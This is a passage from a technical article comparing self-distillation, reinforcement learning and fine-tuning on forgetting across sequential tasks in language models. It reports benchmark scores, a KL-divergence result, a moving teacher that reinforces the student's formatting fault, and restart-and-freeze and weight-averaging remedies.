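| Tool calls | 56.21 | 41.13 | 0.00 | 69.12 | 59.00 | 0.05 |
| Coding | 57.29 | 34.38 | 0.00 | 69.90 | 52.55 | 0.02 |

Self-distillation with the frozen teacher scored almost 12 points higher than RL on math after the first stage. By the end it had lost nearly all of that gain, while RL had kept improving on math during the later tasks. With the moving teacher, the model stopped producing usable answers.

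Self-distillation kept some of what it had learned. With the frozen teacher, its science score ended at 70.71 percent, well above RL's 61.85, but its tool-call score fell from 48.90 percent before any training to 9.93. The tool-call score dropped about 11 points during the stage meant to teach tool calls, which was a failure to learn, and another 27 while the model learned coding.

The gap also appeared in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. RL and self-distillation both reached 52.08 percent on AIME after training on math, but after three more tasks RL scored 54.17 percent and self-distillation 37.29. When a Qwen3 model without long reasoning was trained on the first three tasks, its mean score rose from 51.61 to 71.84 percent with RL and fell to 11.63 with self-distillation. SFT on stored text ended at zero, so these experiments do not favor teacher text.

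RL and self-distillation both used student rollouts, but only self-distillation caused forgetting, so student rollouts are not sufficient to prevent it. In the controlled study by Piskorz and colleagues, student rollouts made little difference to forgetting. It is less clear why RL and self-distillation differed here, because Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for RL and $10^{-5}$ for self-distillation. The larger steps may account for some of the faster learning and some of the forgetting. The small Llama students forgot almost nothing at the higher rate, which suggests that the learning rate isn't the whole cause. But those students wrote short answers for 150 steps on one task, while the model Wang and colleagues trained wrote responses of up to 14,336 tokens on four tasks.

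A model trained with SDFT did keep its earlier skills over three tasks, but it was one that answers briefly, without long reasoning.

### Drift and copied faults

Wang and colleagues attribute the forgetting partly to drift, or how far training moves the model. RL changed the model's weights and responses least. Self-distillation changed them more, and most when the loss also covered the reasoning, which the standard version leaves out. Drift doesn't fully predict the damage, though. The version with a loss on the reasoning drifted furthest and still had a mean score of 42.84 percent at the end, while the moving-teacher version drifted less and collapsed.

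They also prove a result about where the two methods aim. Let $P_0$ be the original model, $P$ the model that self-distillation is trying to produce, and $Q$ the model closest to the original among all those that succeed as often as $P$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)=\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The last term is the extra distance from copying the teacher's particular way of succeeding. In the earlier example of a question with two correct answers, copying a teacher that always writes B adds about 1.4 nats without making the student more accurate. Student rollouts don't remove this term, because it depends on the teacher's probabilities, not on who wrote the text.

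The theorem predicts more forgetting only if greater KL means more forgetting, which the results of Davion and Rui support only weakly. RL also isn't certain to reach $Q$ in practice. Like the theorem, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) attributes forgetting to the training target, in this case for SFT in a simple classifier that outputs one token. Even if every demonstration is correct, SFT also fits the demonstrations' style, which can shift the boundary the model had learned between right and wrong answers. In this classifier, RL that treats all correct answers alike avoids the problem.

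As in the base-nine study, a moving teacher can train the student's mistakes back into the student. The math and science prompts asked for the final answer in a box, using a formatting command, but tool calls need a different format. During the tool-call stage, the model with the moving teacher began to repeat the box command. Wang and colleagues propose that the teacher picked up this habit from the student and then reinforced it with each update. The divergence between student and teacher fell sharply as the model collapsed, because both had the same fault. The falling loss therefore did not mean that the model was improving, just as it hadn't when the Llama student and its teacher were both guessing.

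Several changes reduced the collapse but did not prevent it. Leaving a random 75 percent of tokens out of the loss raised the mean score after the third stage from 0.05 to 23.51 percent. When the third stage taught coding instead of tool calls, the model scored 17.09 percent on AIME afterward but could hardly make a tool call.

Forgetting after a single task was also uneven. After math training with the frozen teacher, scores fell from 62.94 to 58.72 percent on graduate-level science questions and from 81.62 to 74.50 percent on logic puzzles, while tool calls and coding held steady or improved. Wang and colleagues compared the tasks' prompts and found the largest losses on tasks of intermediate similarity. Such tasks may be similar enough for training to affect them but too different to benefit. A developer who checks for forgetting only on very similar or very different tasks could miss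 most of it.

### A teacher that changes less often

A moving teacher stays up to date with the student, but because it changes at every step, random fluctuations enter the targets immediately. To keep the teacher current without these fluctuations, Wang and colleagues proposed restart-and-freeze, in which the teacher moves toward the student every ten steps and stays fixed in between. Ten moves of 5 percent cover about 40 percent of the distance to a student that stands still, since $1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40$, so they compared moving 5 percent at every step with moving 40 percent every ten steps. They also tried replacing the teacher completely with the current student.

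The results below are from math training alone.

| Teacher | AIME (%) | Logic puzzles (%) | Mean of five benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.71 | 81.62 | 67.43 |
| Frozen | 56.42 | 74.50 | 71.88 |
| Moves 5% at every step | 34.38 | 73.68 | 65.34 |
| Moves 40% every ten steps | 55.00 | 73.50 | 71.84 |
| Replaced by the student every ten steps | 57.50 | 74.68 | 72.94 |

Updating the teacher less often recovered almost all of the math accuracy lost with a continuously updated teacher, and complete replacement did slightly better than a frozen teacher on all five benchmarks. Neither did much for the abilities that math training had damaged, and the logic score stayed about 7 points below its original level with every teacher. Restart-and-freeze therefore makes self-distillation learn more reliably, but the published results don't show that it reduces forgetting over a sequence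 of tasks.

Moving the trained model's weights partway back toward the original preserved more of its earlier abilities. Wang and colleagues averaged the math-trained model's weights with its weights from before training. The averaged model scored 62.25 percent on the graduate-level science questions, nearly as high as the untrained model, and 76.42 on logic puzzles. Keeping only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix, at half strength, raised the logic score to 79.38. Both versions lost some of the math gain, scoring 51.67 and 50.21 percent on AIME instead of 56.42. Halving the change after training serves much the same purpose as lowering the learning rate, but a developer can try several strengths without retraining.
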